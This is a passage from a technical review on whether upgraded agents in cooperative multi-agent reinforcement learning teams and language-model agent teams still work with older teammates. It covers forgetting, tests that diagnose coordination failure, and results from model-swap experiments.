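| First choice | 33 | 48 | 56 | 94 |
| Second choice, after matching actions | 36 | 60 | 119 | 84 |
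| Second choice, after different actions | 101 | 27 | 59 | 34 |

The library holds two teams. In the better one, agent 1 plays 0 and agent 2 plays 1, then both play 0, for a total of 33 + 94 + 101 + 59 = 287. The other team starts the same way, but agent 1 then plays 1, and the total is 213.

When each agent chooses for itself, it picks the action with the higher stored value. For agent 1, playing 0 has a stored value of 33 + 101 = 134, and playing 1 has 84. Both values depend on agent 2 playing 1, as it does in both stored teams. For agent 2, playing 0 has a stored value of 56 + 119 = 175, and playing 1 has 153. Both agents therefore play 0, and because their actions match, agent 1 can no longer earn the 101 included in its stored value. Even with the best second choice available, the agents earn a total of 33 + 56 + 60 + 119 = 268, which is 19 less than the better stored team. Agent 2 earns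 its stored value of 175, but agent 1 earns 93 instead of 134.

The best possible score is 321, which requires both agents to play 1 first. A central controller that chooses joint actions from the same library finds it.

Part of the loss in this example arises because each agent counts only its own reward. If both agents shared a common reward and rated their actions by the team's total, both would play 1 and the team would reach 321. But a common reward does not always prevent such losses. Suppose two robots are on either side of a narrow door. The team scores 5 if both wait, 6 or 7 if only one goes through, depending on which robot it is, and 0 if both go, because they jam. Each robot learned the values of its actions with a teammate that waited, so both go and the team scores 0.

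### When separate choices are safe

Zhao and Li prove that separate choices are never worse than the best stored team if two conditions hold. The first, selection alignment, requires that the agents can reach a best joint action by choosing separately. In any state s, the set of best joint actions must consist of all combinations of the agents' individual best actions:

$$A^*(s) = \prod_i A_i^*(s)$$

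Two versions that each play optimally with their own teammates can still fail together when two levers give the same reward. A pair does best if both agents pull A or both pull B, but not if they pull different levers. In the two-stage task, optimal versions do work together, because every situation has a single best joint action.

The other condition, value validity, requires the stored values to be correct for the team that actually forms. Agent 1's value of 134 violated this condition. Value validity holds if no agent's actions affect another's situation or reward, as when robots work in separate rooms.

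A further result concerns supermodularity, the property that one agent gains more from moving to a higher-numbered action when the others do so too. For two agents with two actions each, the library's joint value g must satisfy

$$g(1,1) + g(0,0) \;\geq\; g(1,0) + g(0,1)$$

If g has this property in every state and the agents break ties in the same way, separate choices do at least as well as switching the whole team together. The proof covers only joint values that are sums of the agents' individual values. The result is also little help to someone upgrading part of a team. In the lever game, the inequality holds because 0.8 + 1.0 is more than 0 + 0, and agents free to choose would both pull the better lever, but an agent stuck on an old version can't.

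Switching the whole team together is safe in any task, provided the agents' value estimates are accurate. In each state, all the agents follow whichever stored team has the highest value from there, so each agent acts with the teammates its values were estimated for.

Zhao and Li tested both rules, separate choices and whole-team switching, in a small grid world where two agents gather resources and may collide. When agents heading for the same cell never blocked each other, separate choices scored 38.77 and whole-team switching scored 31.52. When they always blocked each other, separate choices scored 7.07, but whole-team switching still scored 31.24. Separate choices scored lower with larger teams, falling to −37.00 with five agents.

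These figures reflect two errors, because the stored values also left out the penalty for collisions. That omission could cause whole-team switching to fail too. When the library included a team whose members competed for the same area, the rule overestimated that team's value and selected it, and the score fell to 7.08.

### From changing goals to changing versions

Applying these theorems to upgrades is an inference, and they don't imply that a partial upgrade will fail. A partial upgrade resembles an unsynchronised choice between two stored teams, the old and the new. But each agent in an upgraded team runs a fixed policy that the engineer gave it, rather than looking up values and choosing between versions.

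In the two-stage task, some partial upgrades from the team that scores 287 to the team that scores 321 are harmless. Upgrading only agent 1 raises the score to 321. Upgrading only agent 2 leaves the score at 287, provided that agent 2 chooses well in a situation the new team never reaches.

Another pair of versions does clash. Suppose the old team is the one that scored 268 and the new team is the one that scores 287. In the new team, the agents' first actions always differ, so agent 1 only needs a good second action for that situation. It plays 0, which earns 101. When the new agent 1 is paired with the old agent 2, their first actions match. Agent 1's training gave it no reason to prepare for this situation, and it still plays 0, which now earns 36, although playing 1 would earn 60. The mixed team scores 244, less than either unmixed team.

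For versions, whole-team switching means upgrading every agent or none, which isn't always possible.

### When training overwrites old teamwork

A new version develops from the old one, so its network once worked well with the old teammates. Further training adjusts the same parameters to suit the current team, and the reward does not penalise losing the earlier ability. Researchers call this loss catastrophic forgetting.

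Nekoei, Badrinaaraayanan and colleagues (2021), in *Continuous Coordination As a Realistic Scenario for Lifelong Learning*, measured it in Hanabi, the card game of limited hints. They trained one agent with a series of frozen partners that worked badly with one another. If a_{i,j} is the agent's score with partner j after training with partner i, the amount it has forgotten about partner j by the time it has trained with partner t is

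$$f_j = \max_{l < t} a_{l,j} - a_{t,j}$$

This is the agent's best earlier score with that partner minus its present one. The average over all earlier partners gives the forgetting score. Some of the results on the harder set of partners were:

| Training method | Average score | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|
| One partner after another, Adam | 0.39 | 0.60 |
| One partner after another, SGD | 0.52 | 0.15 |
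| Experience replay, Adam | 0.44 | 0.26 |
| Experience replay, SGD | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Online elastic weight consolidation, Adam | 0.55 | 0.28 |
| All partners together, Adam | 0.70 | 0 |

Adam and SGD are two standard rules for adjusting a network's parameters. Experience replay adds stored games played with earlier partners to the training data. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) penalises changes to the parameters that mattered most for playing with earlier partners, and its online form keeps one running estimate of each parameter's importance.

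Scores are scaled from 0 to 1, so forgetting of 0.60 means a loss of 15 of Hanabi's 25 points. Agents trained with Adam adapted faster to the current partner but forgot much more. Low forgetting doesn't guarantee good teamwork. Agents trained using replay with SGD forgot the least, but their average score was well below that of agents trained with all the partners together.

Brief retraining recovered some of the lost skill. When Nekoei and colleagues retrained the agent briefly with each old partner before testing it, forgetting under sequential training with Adam fell from 0.60 to 0.44. Training with a series of partners also improved play with unfamiliar ones. One agent that used replay improved its score with unfamiliar partners by about 8 points, to 16.3 out of 25, but its score with a copy of itself fell by about 3 points, to 20.9.

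Later studies found the same problem in other tasks. Yuan and colleagues trained agents with one group of teammates after another, in a fixed order, and measured how the return with earlier groups changed. With ordinary fine-tuning, that return fell in all four tasks, by 0.31 to 1.24. Replay nearly prevented the loss in two tasks, but the return still fell by 0.50 in a StarCraft battle. With their own method, Macop, the change ranged from −0.02 to +0.04. Macop adds a separate output layer when a new group needs one and penalises changes to the layers that all groups share.

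Tomilin, van den Boogaard and colleagues (2025), in *MEAL*, trained an Overcooked agent with eight frozen partners in turn, for 100 million steps each. The partners included scripted cooks, planning programs and trained agents. With fine-tuning, the agent forgot sharply whenever the partner changed, and in one kitchen it hardly delivered any soup. It retained far more with Online EWC and a similar method. Separate output layers helped these two methods but not fine-tuning, because fine-tuning still changed the shared layers.

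Other experiments by Tomilin and colleagues changed the kitchen instead of the partner, and they suggest how forgetting might grow with larger teams and many releases. With online EWC on medium-difficulty kitchens, forgetting rose from 0.06 with two agents to 0.82 with four. Ordinary EWC and online EWC performed about equally well over a sequence of 10 kitchens, scoring 1.60 and 1.55, but over 100 kitchens ordinary EWC scored 0.23 and online EWC scored 1.45. A method that works with a few old versions may therefore fail with many.

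None of these three studies paired an agent with earlier checkpoints of its own team. Their partners were often chosen or trained to differ from one another, whereas versions of a team that are close together may behave almost identically. So the studies' figures probably overstate how much an agent forgets between two such versions. They are more relevant to versions separated by long training or a major change of strategy.

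### Predictions for the two compatibility tests

The frontier-exclusive test puts one old type among new ones, and the frontier-inclusive test puts one new type among old ones. Each cause should affect them somewhat differently:

| Cause | Frontier-exclusive test | Frontier-inclusive test | Pattern across past versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed convention | One type follows the old convention | One type follows the new convention | A sudden drop for versions from before the change |
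| Outdated values | Largest loss when the old type strongly affects the others | Largest loss when the new type strongly affects the others | Follows changes in behaviour, not age |
| Forgetting | Several new types each mishandle one old type | One new type mishandles all its teammates | A loss that grows with further training |

If two conventions are equally good and both versions are equally skilled, both tests should produce about the same score, whichever convention is newer. In each test, one member follows a different convention from the rest of the team. Both scores will be low if every type must follow the same convention, and high if a majority is enough.

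Outdated values needn't produce that symmetry, because the loss depends on which type changes the situations that the others face. When the team that scores 268 is upgraded to the one that scores 287, upgrading agent 1 first lowers the score to 244, but upgrading agent 2 first raises it to 287. Reducing the interaction between types, for instance by giving robots wider corridors, should shrink the loss even if the versions stay the same.

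Forgetting affects only the new policies, and the frontier-inclusive test comes close to measuring it directly. When the engineers saved the old version, type d's policy scored J(∅) with its teammates. Its newest version scores J({d}) with the same teammates. With a single earlier checkpoint, the Hanabi study measures forgetting as the difference, J(∅) − J({d}). This difference should start near zero and grow as training continues, although improvements in individual skill can mask forgetting. The frontier-exclusive score could be higher or lower, depending on whether one badly affected agent does more harm than several mildly affected ones.

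A low frontier-inclusive score could therefore come from forgetting or from a changed convention. To distinguish them, an experimenter could first tell the new policy which version its teammates are running, if it has an input for that. If the score recovered immediately, that would show the new policy could still follow the old convention. If nothing changed, the experimenter could briefly retrain the new policy beside the frozen old teammates, and do the same with an equally strong policy from a separate run. If the new policy adapted faster than the other one, that would suggest it had kept some of the old skill. Retraining the old policy beside frozen new teammates would show how much of the failure came from the old policy.

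The method in *Learning Heterogeneous Agent Cooperation via Multiagent League Training* (HLT) counters forgetting in the new policies and lets them switch conventions, but it does neither for the old policies, which are frozen. If outdated values in the old policies caused most of the failures, HLT could help only by training the new policies to act in ways the old ones can handle.

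## What a failed mix says about how a team coordinates

A failed mix can look like evidence that the new team's coordination is brittle, meaning that it works only while teammates behave almost exactly as they did in training. Operators have reason to care, because a brittle team could also fail with no old policies in it, for instance when a worn motor slows one robot down. The argument has four steps:

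1. The mixed team scores below the all-old baseline.
2. The old members do well in their own team.
3. There is more than one way to do the task.
4. Therefore, the new policy depends on particular teammate behaviour that the task does not require.

Suppose a team of new drones and old vehicles scores lower than the all-old team. The old drones earned the higher score with the same vehicles, so the new drones are missing a way of working with those vehicles that is known to exist. This argument does not apply to the mixed teams in *Learning Heterogeneous Agent Cooperation via Multiagent League Training* (HLT) whose past group was of middling strength, because they clearly beat the all-old baseline.

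Even when all four steps hold, they don't show that the team is brittle. A driver who learned in Britain relies on others keeping left, which driving itself doesn't require, but copes every day with slow, hesitant and aggressive drivers who do keep left. This driver depends on a convention but isn't brittle. An experimenter would also have to show that small departures from the trained behaviour cause failure, and an old version may be a large departure.

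### Old teammates that are merely weak

Weak teammates are a good explanation for a mixed team that scores below the all-new team, but a poor one for a team that scores below the all-old baseline. *ZSC-Eval* (2023), a toolkit for testing agents with unfamiliar partners, corrects for weak partners by dividing the team's score by the best score that anyone could get with them:

$$\text{best-response proximity} = \frac{J(\pi, \text{partner})}{J(\text{best response to partner},\ \text{partner})}$$

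In practice, the denominator comes from training a new agent beside the frozen partner. When the partner is an old version, the all-old team's score already sets a minimum for the denominator. If the all-old team wins 60% of its games and the mixed team wins 40%, the ratio is at most 0.4/0.6, or 0.67, however weak the old members are.

Another way to control for skill is to pair the new policy with a member of an equally good team from a separate training run. Hu and colleagues did this in Hanabi, a card game in which players give each other a limited number of hints. Agents trained with one algorithm averaged 23.97 points out of 25 with their own partners but 2.52 with equally strong partners from other runs. Training the agents to also predict which cards were playable hardly changed the score with their own partners (24.09) but raised the score with other partners to 17.65. A team's own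 score is therefore a very poor measure of how much its members depend on one another.

The same control can also show little loss from mixing runs. In *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026), driving agents from five separate runs did about as well with one another as with partners from their own run. If an upgrade of such agents failed, the cause would have to be something other than a habit peculiar to one run.

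### A better plan that needs everyone

In the stag hunt game, two hunters can catch a stag only together, but either can catch a hare alone. Suppose a stag is worth 10 to the team and a hare 3. The old team hunts hares and scores 6, and the new team hunts stags and scores 10. A mixed team scores 3, because the old member catches a hare while the new member waits for a stag it can't catch alone.

The first three steps of the argument hold here, but the new hunter may have done nothing wrong. If hunters must commit before they can see each other, no policy can get both 10 with a new partner and 6 with an old one, so the better plan requires depending on the partner. But if the new hunter can see its partner going after a hare and still waits for the stag, it could have done better.

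Some plans in cooking games also fail when only one cook adopts them. In an Overcooked kitchen called Counter Circuit, two cooks can each carry their own onions to the pot, or one can pass onions across the counter to the other, which is faster if both take part. In *Who is Helping Whom?*, Biswas, Palod and colleagues (2025) paired each of four trained agents with a scripted cook that always passed onions. The agents failed to act on 76% to 100% of its attempts to cooperate. Two of them scored nothing, and a third scored 36, compared with 120 when paired with a copy of itself.

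An engineer can test whether a new policy's dependence on new teammates was avoidable by training one policy with both old and new teammates, letting it observe them as it would after deployment. If this policy scores close to an all-old team when paired with old teammates and close to an all-new team when paired with new ones, the dependence was avoidable. If it can't do both, even with plenty of training, the better plan probably requires every member to follow it.

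### One indispensable role

In Forced Coordination, another Overcooked kitchen, one cook has to pass ingredients and tools to the other. *Mastering Zero-Shot Interactions in Cooperative and Competitive Simultaneous Games* (2024) points out that because each cook has a distinct job, the weaker one limits the team's score. If the first cook stops passing onions, the second can't make soup, however adaptable it is.

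The HLT team's win rate fell by 90% with near-random drones, which fits this explanation. But those past groups won almost no games as whole teams, so the result doesn't satisfy the first two steps of the argument either.

The control fills the role with an equally skilled member from another training run. If the score recovers, the team needs the job done well but not in one particular way. Replacing each member in turn with a random policy shows which roles the team can't do without.

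### Unfamiliar situations

An old teammate can also lead the new policy into situations it has never seen, even when both follow the same convention. If a cook always leaves plates on the left-hand counter during training, its partner may not learn what to do with a plate on the right. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* notes that a strong team's own play leaves its policies under-specified in many states, so training hardly constrains what the agents would do there.

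Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025), in *OvercookedV2*, measured how much of the trouble with unfamiliar partners comes from this. They trained ten agents in the ordinary way and ten more whose episodes began from states that had come up when policies from different runs played together. The second group had seen the situations that strangers create, but its members still trained only with copies of themselves. The average scores were:

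| Kitchen | Ordinary, own partner | Ordinary, other run | Varied starts, own partner | Varied starts, other run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |

In Forced Coordination, varied starting states removed nearly all of the loss with unfamiliar partners. In Counter Circuit, they raised agents' scores with unfamiliar partners from 36% to 76% of their usual score. Most of these failures can't have come from irreconcilable conventions, because the agents never practised with other agents' conventions. Some of the improvement in the other two kitchens may come from better play overall, since scores with the agents' own partners rose too.

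The group then built kitchens in which only one cook can see the recipe, so the cooks need to communicate. Varied starting states helped much less there. In one simple kitchen, the score with partners from other runs rose from −55 to −17, compared with about 155 for the agents' own teams. In a larger version, the score didn't improve at all. Recordings of play showed that scores stayed low because agents had learned to signal the recipe, for example by placing an ingredient on the middle counter, and a partner from another run would stall or keep delivering the wrong soup.

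An engineer can adapt this idea to a failed upgrade without retraining anything. The engineer records states from the mixed team's games, starts a team of only new agents from those states, and checks whether it recovers. If the new agents still get stuck, unfamiliar situations are enough to explain the failure. If they recover, the old teammates' continuing behaviour is the more likely cause.

*Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents* (2021) tests these two abilities separately, using unusual states for one and unusual partners for the other. A hand-designed planning agent passed 86% of the unusual-state tests and 95% of the unusual-partner tests, far more than agents trained by deep reinforcement learning. Failure in unfamiliar states is still a kind of brittleness, but the remedy is more varied training situations, which need not involve old teammates.

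### Noise and inspection

The most direct test for brittleness is to make one member of the all-new team act at random a small fraction of the time and measure how much performance drops. This requires no older policy. *Understanding Iterative Combinatorial Auction Designs via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) recommends adding such noise during training, at a rate of about 1%, to steer agents away from what it calls brittle equilibria, which demand perfect coordination.

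Even a member that acts at random with only 1% probability at each step makes at least one random choice in 63% of 100-step episodes. Random actions can also do harm directly, such as driving a robot off a ledge, and such a failure is not evidence about its teammates. A milder disturbance would have the member choose at random only among actions that its own policy rates almost equally.

Watching the agents play can then show what went wrong more plainly than a score can. Hu and colleagues tabulated how often each Hanabi agent responded to each possible action by its partner with each of its own actions. In one mismatched pair, the agents' conventions clashed because one agent hinted a certain colour to mean "discard your first card", while its partner took the hint as an instruction to play its second card.

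Together, the controls give each explanation a different pattern:

| Explanation | Equally skilled partner from another run | Usual partner with slight noise | Further check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak old members | Good score | Good score | A fresh partner trained for the old members also scores poorly |
| Plan that needs everyone | Good if the other run found the same plan | Good score | One policy trained with both versions can't keep both scores |
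| Indispensable role | Good score | Good score | A random policy does far more damage in that role than in others |
| Different conventions | Poor unless the conventions happen to match | Good score | The same action gets a different response in each version |
| Brittle coordination | Usually poor | Poor score | The new team also fails from states recorded in mixed games |

Real failures can have several causes at once, so these patterns are a guide and won't always be clean.

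### When a mixed team passes

Passing a compatibility test can mislead too, because a strong member may make up for the others' weaknesses. *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)* (2025) describes agents trained to cook with a variety of partners. When an agent was fast enough, it learned a policy that didn't depend on what its partner was like. Such an agent would pass almost any compatibility test because it hardly needs a teammate.

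Biswas and colleagues measured teamwork by counting how often one cook's action enabled a later one by the other, such as putting down an onion that the other picks up. They called these links constructive if the object went into a finished dish and wasn't just handed back and forth. In Counter Circuit, where one cook can do everything, two kinds of agent both scored 120 with copies of themselves, but one pair averaged 10.2 constructive links and the other 1.8. In games with human partners, the correlation between score and constructive links was 0.81 in Forced Coordination but only 0.19 in Counter Circuit. So a good score is decent evidence of teamwork only where the task requires it.

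Language-model teams can have the same problem. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) reports that replacing the lead agent changed a team's score significantly, while replacing the specialists produced about as many wins as losses. The score depended on the final document, which the lead could often fill out from its own files.

Redundancy can also hide incompatibility between policies. In *N-Agent Ad Hoc Teamwork*, mixing members from different algorithms usually reduced performance much more than it did in the large 10v11 battle. Perhaps a team of ten can still perform well with one or two incompatible members, though the study didn't test that explanation. A control that replaces the old members with random agents would show whether a mixed team's success is evidence of compatibility.

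### Replaying trained predators with other partners

In *Does Centralized Learning Help Embodied Agents Coordinate*, Atif, Atif and colleagues (2026) applied several of these controls to one task. Two predators chased two prey around a small grid, and either predator could make a capture alone. Some predators learned separately and others learned values for their joint actions. After training, the experimenters froze the agents and tested each predator with its usual partner, a random partner and a partner from another run.

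They asked whether each pair beat its parts. If c is the number of captures per step, 1 and 2 are the trained predators and r is a random one, the measure is

$$c(1,2) - c(1,r) - c(r,2) + c(r,r)$$

The measure is zero when two hunters contribute independently. It uses the straight-line null model, with random agents in place of old ones. That model suits this task because independent captures roughly add up.

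The experiment covered 24 combinations of learning methods, speeds and stamina limits, with ten runs each. On a 5×5 grid, trained predators were together at a capture more often than random ones in 20 combinations, a possible sign of teamwork, but they approached the prey from opposite sides less often in 21. The pair outperformed its individual members in only two combinations, by 0.009 and 0.023 captures per step. Both gains disappeared when the agents always took their best move instead of moving at random 10% of the time. On an 8×8 grid, no pair outperformed its individual members.

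Watching a team play can give a false impression of coordination. On the larger grid, many actions had equal estimated values, and one version of the code broke ties by taking the first action on the list, a move to the right. Predators with this rule moved in step more than predators that broke ties at random, yet they gained nothing from hunting together. Swapping in a partner from another run of the same code wouldn't reveal this habit, because all the runs share it.

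The partners from other runs were not a perfect control either. Each run had its own layout of obstacles, so these partners had learned on a different map, and a poor result could come from the map as easily as from the partner. The larger limitation is that the task never requires teamwork. This is why most trained pairs did no better than their members did separately, and it could also let a mixture of old and new predators pass easily. The experimenters built a variant in which a capture takes two predators but did not run it.

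### Searching for coordination failures

Instead of changing the partners, Gross, Betten and Spieker (2026), in *Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, looked for starting states from which an unmixed team fails. Their method, DisQ, works with agents that each estimate a Q-value, the return they expect from an action. Because the agents share a reward, their best estimates should roughly agree. The method adds up the disagreements between every pair of agents:

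$$D(s) = \sum_{i<j} \left|\, \max_a Q_i(o_i, a) - \max_a Q_j(o_j, a) \,\right|$$

where oᵢ is what agent i observes in state s. DisQ runs an episode only if D(s) at the start is above a threshold, set so that about one starting state in ten qualifies. Checking a state takes one pass through each agent's network and no simulation.

A failure here is a reward in roughly the worst 5% of those the team gets from random starting states. In a task where a speaker tells a listener which landmark to go to, separately trained agents failed in 5% of random tests. A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly alters the starting positions to find worse ones, raised this to 10.8%. Adding DisQ raised it to 22.7%, or 1,008 failures in 4,444 episodes. In one three-agent task, however, the method found fewer failures than random testing, and it made no useful difference in a game where the starting positions hardly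 affected the outcome.

Gross and colleagues define a coordination failure as one caused by incompatible choices rather than by one agent's inability to act well alone. They acknowledge that a reward threshold can't distinguish the two, so they also counted visible mishaps as a check. In a task where two agents spread out to cover landmarks, separately trained agents collided in 47.6% of failed episodes and 21.7% of the others. The listener ended up nearest the wrong landmark in 99% of failures, but also in 64% of the episodes that counted as successes. Incompatible choices are therefore a plausible cause of many failures, but these figures don't establish that they caused any particular one.

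DisQ works poorly on many less-trained policies because their Q-values are bad estimates. Two agents' Q-values may then differ because one agent's estimates of future reward are wrong, even if the agents' actions fit together well. For separately trained agents in the landmark-covering task, adding DisQ to the genetic search halved the failure rate after 4,000 training steps, from 25.6% to 12.8%, but more than doubled it after 32,000 steps, from 9.5% to 21.7%.

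The pattern was less clear when the agents shared a network. Filtering random tests with DisQ lowered the failure rate from 5% to 2.7% after 10 million steps and raised it to 7.7% after 100 million, as the explanation predicts. But it also raised the rate to 7.9% at the earliest stage, when the estimates should have been worst. Those teams' average reward was far lower after 10 million steps than after 10,000, so training time was a poor measure of how good their estimates were.

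This weakness matters for mixed versions because the old member is usually the less-trained one. Its estimates also describe a different team. A new drone may estimate a higher return than an old vehicle just because its own team won more often, and that difference doesn't show whether they will clash. The threshold would adjust to a constant difference, but DisQ would still favour states where the new version predicts the greatest improvement, which aren't necessarily the dangerous ones. DisQ also can't be applied directly to HLT, which has a single critic for the whole team, so there are no separate estimates to compare.

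## Replacing one model in a team of language-model agents

Agents built on large language models often coordinate by text. Each agent reads the conversation so far and adds a message. Replacing one agent therefore changes what the others read, even though their own models stay the same. Suppose a planner has always numbered its steps, and a checker has learned in training to refer to them by number. Replacing the planner with a better one that writes in paragraphs could leave the checker without step numbers to refer to.

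Unlike agents that learn a game from scratch, language models can read and write ordinary language before they join a team, so two models that have never trained together can usually understand each other. Team training may then add habits that only the team's members share. A test of version compatibility needs a team that trained together, with one member replaced by a later version of itself. If the members never trained together, the result mainly shows how their abilities combine.

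### Training on old conversations

*TeamTR* (Xie, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies teams whose members take turns writing to one conversation. Each stage of training updates every agent once, one after another. A common shortcut is to generate a batch of conversations at the start of a stage and use it for every update. By the time the last agent is updated, its teammates have changed, so the batch no longer represents the conversations the team would produce.

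TeamTR generates new conversations after each agent's update and limits how far any update can go. If π is an agent's policy before the update and π′ its policy afterwards, the limit is

$$\mathbb{E}_{s}\big[\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s)\,\|\,\pi'(\cdot \mid s)\big)\big] \;\leq\; \delta$$

where s is a conversation that the current team produces. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, D_KL, is the average of log(π/π′) over the messages that the old policy would write, so it is large when the new policy rarely writes such messages. Xie and colleagues mostly use δ = 0.01. At that value, the two policies' probabilities for any kind of message differ by at most √(δ/2), or about 7 percentage points, on average over conversations.

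For a team of n agents, this limit gives a lower bound on the improvement from one stage:

$$J(\text{after}) - J(\text{before}) \;\geq\; \sum_{i=1}^{n} \Big( L_i - \frac{\zeta_i}{1-\gamma} \Big) \;-\; C\,n\sqrt{\delta}$$

Here Lᵢ is the estimated gain from agent i's update, based on the training data, and ζᵢ allows for errors in estimating how good each message was. A_max is the most by which one message can be better or worse than the team's average, and γ is the discount factor. The last term penalizes each update for how much it changes the team's conversations, and its constant C is √2 · γ · A_max / (1 − γ)².

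The penalty is larger with stale data because the mismatches accumulate. The first agent's data is current, the second agent's is one update out of date, and so on. Each missed update adds √δ, as does the agent's own update, so the kth agent contributes k√δ and the total is (1 + 2 + … + n)√δ, or n(n + 1)/2 · √δ. The table leaves out the constant C, which is the same in both cases.

| Agents | Penalty with fresh data | Penalty with stale data |
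|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3√δ = 0.3 | 6√δ = 0.6 |
| 8 | 8√δ = 0.8 | 36√δ = 3.6 |

Xie and colleagues summarise this as growth proportional to n√δ with fresh data and n²√δ with stale data. The second expression describes only the rate of growth. Taken literally, it would give 0.9 and 6.4.

The bound may guarantee very little. When δ = 0.01 and γ is above about 0.88, the fresh-data penalty exceeds the largest possible gain from the Lᵢ terms. Xie and colleagues recommend treating their logged version of the bound as a training diagnostic, not a literal guarantee.

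The predicted growth appeared in practice. Xie and colleagues trained teams of two to eight copies of a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on mathematics problems and measured the gap between the gains predicted from stale and fresh conversations. When the teams trained on stale conversations, the gap rose from 0.21 for three agents to 1.89 for eight, and accuracy fell from 79.5% to 58.7%. With fresh conversations, the gap rose only from 0.05 to 0.15, and accuracy improved from 85.2% to 87.9%. The published averages imply somewhat steeper growth with stale data than the paper reports (about n^2.3 instead of n^1.94), but by either estimate the gap grew faster than it did with fresh data.

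Reweighting, the usual correction for stale data, worked poorly here. Once two of three agents had changed, a few conversations had such large weights that the batch's effective size was only 18% of its actual size. In a team of five, it was 4% by the last update. On AIME24, a 2024 American mathematics competition, a team of three larger models scored 74.5% with reweighting, 71.1% with uncorrected stale data and 88.1% with fresh conversations. To generate the fresh conversations, the models processed about 11% more text.

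### Mixed teams inside the training loop

TeamTR also creates mixed teams as it trains. After the first update in a stage, one agent is new and the rest are old, and this team produces the conversations for the next update. If S is the set of agents already updated, the bound for updating agent i is

$$J(S \cup \{i\}) - J(S) \;\geq\; L_i - C\sqrt{\delta} - \frac{\zeta_i}{1-\gamma}$$

When the right-hand side is positive, upgrading agent i alone can't make the team worse. This is a guarantee about a partial upgrade, although Xie and colleagues don't present it that way.

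The bound covers only one order of upgrades. If training updates agents 1, 2 and 3 in turn, the bound applies to a new agent 1 with old agents 2 and 3, but not to a new agent 3 with old agents 1 and 2, because agent 3 learned beside two new teammates. The bound also compares versions one stage apart, whereas an operator's releases might be 20 stages apart. Scores for the intermediate teams would be a good test of version compatibility, but Xie and colleagues don't report them.

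### Swapping in a newer model

They did test what happens when an entirely different model joins a trained team. The team had three Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. After 20 stages, the experimenters replaced the smallest with Qwen3-8B, a newer model with 8 billion parameters, and compared three ways of continuing:

- **Direct swap:** install the new model and resume training at once.
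- **Aligned swap:** first train the new model to imitate the old one on 500 conversations sampled from the old team, until it is within the δ limit, and then resume.
- **Retraining:** start the whole team again and train it for the remaining time.

After the direct swap, accuracy on AIME24 immediately dropped by 18 percentage points (five or six of its 30 problems), then gradually recovered. Alignment removed most of the drop. Retraining from scratch did worse than the aligned swap in the time available.

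The paper reports that alignment led to "substantially higher final performance", by 27% on AIME24 and 24% on a set of detective puzzles. An appendix shows where the first figure comes from. Each row below keeps the changes in the rows above it:

| Set-up | Immediate drop (points) | Accuracy at stage 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct swap | 18.3 | 58.2% |
| Same system prompt for all agents | 12.1 | 67.5% |
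| Reasoning blocks switched off | 8.7 | 73.1% |
| Common format for tool calls | 6.2 | 76.8% |
| Alignment on 500 conversations | 2.9 | 85.3% |

The gain of 27 is the difference between the last row and the first (85.3 − 58.2 = 27.1 percentage points), so the baseline is a direct swap with no format fixes, not the team before the swap. Fixing the formats accounts for 18.6 of those points and alignment for 8.5, though the split might change if alignment came first. Xie and colleagues give no breakdown for the detective puzzles, so it isn't clear whether the 24% is a difference in points or a relative change.

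The experimenters guarded against three routine format mismatches. Qwen2.5 may insert a default system prompt (standing instructions at the start of a conversation) where Qwen3 inserts none, so they set the prompt explicitly for every agent. Some Qwen3 set-ups also write out their reasoning in specially marked blocks, which the experimenters turned off to suit the older agents. The models could also write tool calls (requests to outside programs) differently, so an adapter converted them all to one format before they entered the conversation.

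The δ limit compares two models' probabilities for the same tokens, the pieces of text that language models process. In a check described in the appendix, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 divided 1,000 sample conversations into identical tokens. For models that divide text differently, the alignment method would need a common set of units, which Xie and colleagues leave to future work.

Xie and colleagues prove that the same bounds apply to updates made after the replacement, but not to the replacement itself, which they state may lower the score. Alignment keeps the new model close to the old one on conversations from the old team, but the new team may have different conversations.

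Alignment also delays the benefit of the upgrade until later training. A model that closely imitates its predecessor is compatible largely because it has barely changed the team, so an operator who can't keep training the team would gain little. The experiment doesn't show how much the team gained from the larger model, because none of the three strategies kept the 1.5-billion-parameter model until stage 40.

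This only partly tests version compatibility. The old members had trained with the departing model for 20 stages, but its replacement had never trained in the team and wasn't a later version of the same policy. The initial drop is still good evidence of incompatibility, because a much larger and newer model made the team worse. But about two-thirds of the drop disappeared once the formats matched, so learned teamwork can't have been the main cause.

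*SAT*, a related paper by Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026), makes the stronger claim that any agent can be upgraded without retraining the rest of the team, with a formal guarantee that a lower bound on performance improves. A higher lower bound doesn't guarantee a higher score, and in the experiments, team training continued after each swap.

*SAT* compares the changed teams to teams that had the new members from the start. The original team of three 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 models averaged 56.5 over three benchmarks. Replacing two of them with 8-billion-parameter models raised the average to 66.9, while a team with those same models from the start averaged 66.5. Replacing one with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model gave 55.9, compared with 55.5 for the equivalent team trained from the start. Joining late therefore did no lasting harm, and the small loss with Llama probably wasn't caused by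 its teammates' habits. But *SAT* reports neither the scores immediately after a swap nor a swap without alignment, so a temporary incompatibility could have gone unseen.

### When agents exchange internal states

In some newer systems, one agent sends another its model's internal numerical values instead of text, and a trained interface converts them into input for the second agent. This can be faster than writing and rereading messages, but it leaves the agents without a common language to use if the interface fails.

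A pilot study in *LatBridge* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) replaced the sending model but kept the receiver and the interface. With a small Qwen receiver, accuracy on mathematics problems fell from 12.0% to 0.67%, close to the 0.5% achieved without communication. Accuracy in predicting the next action in a household task fell from 23.6% to zero. With a small Llama receiver, a tenth of the benefit of communication remained in mathematics and none in the household task.

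This is a severe failure of learned coordination, because the interface had adapted to the old sender. It doesn't show how well two versions of the same model would work together, since the old interface might still be able to use the internal states of a lightly updated sender.

### Teams that never trained together

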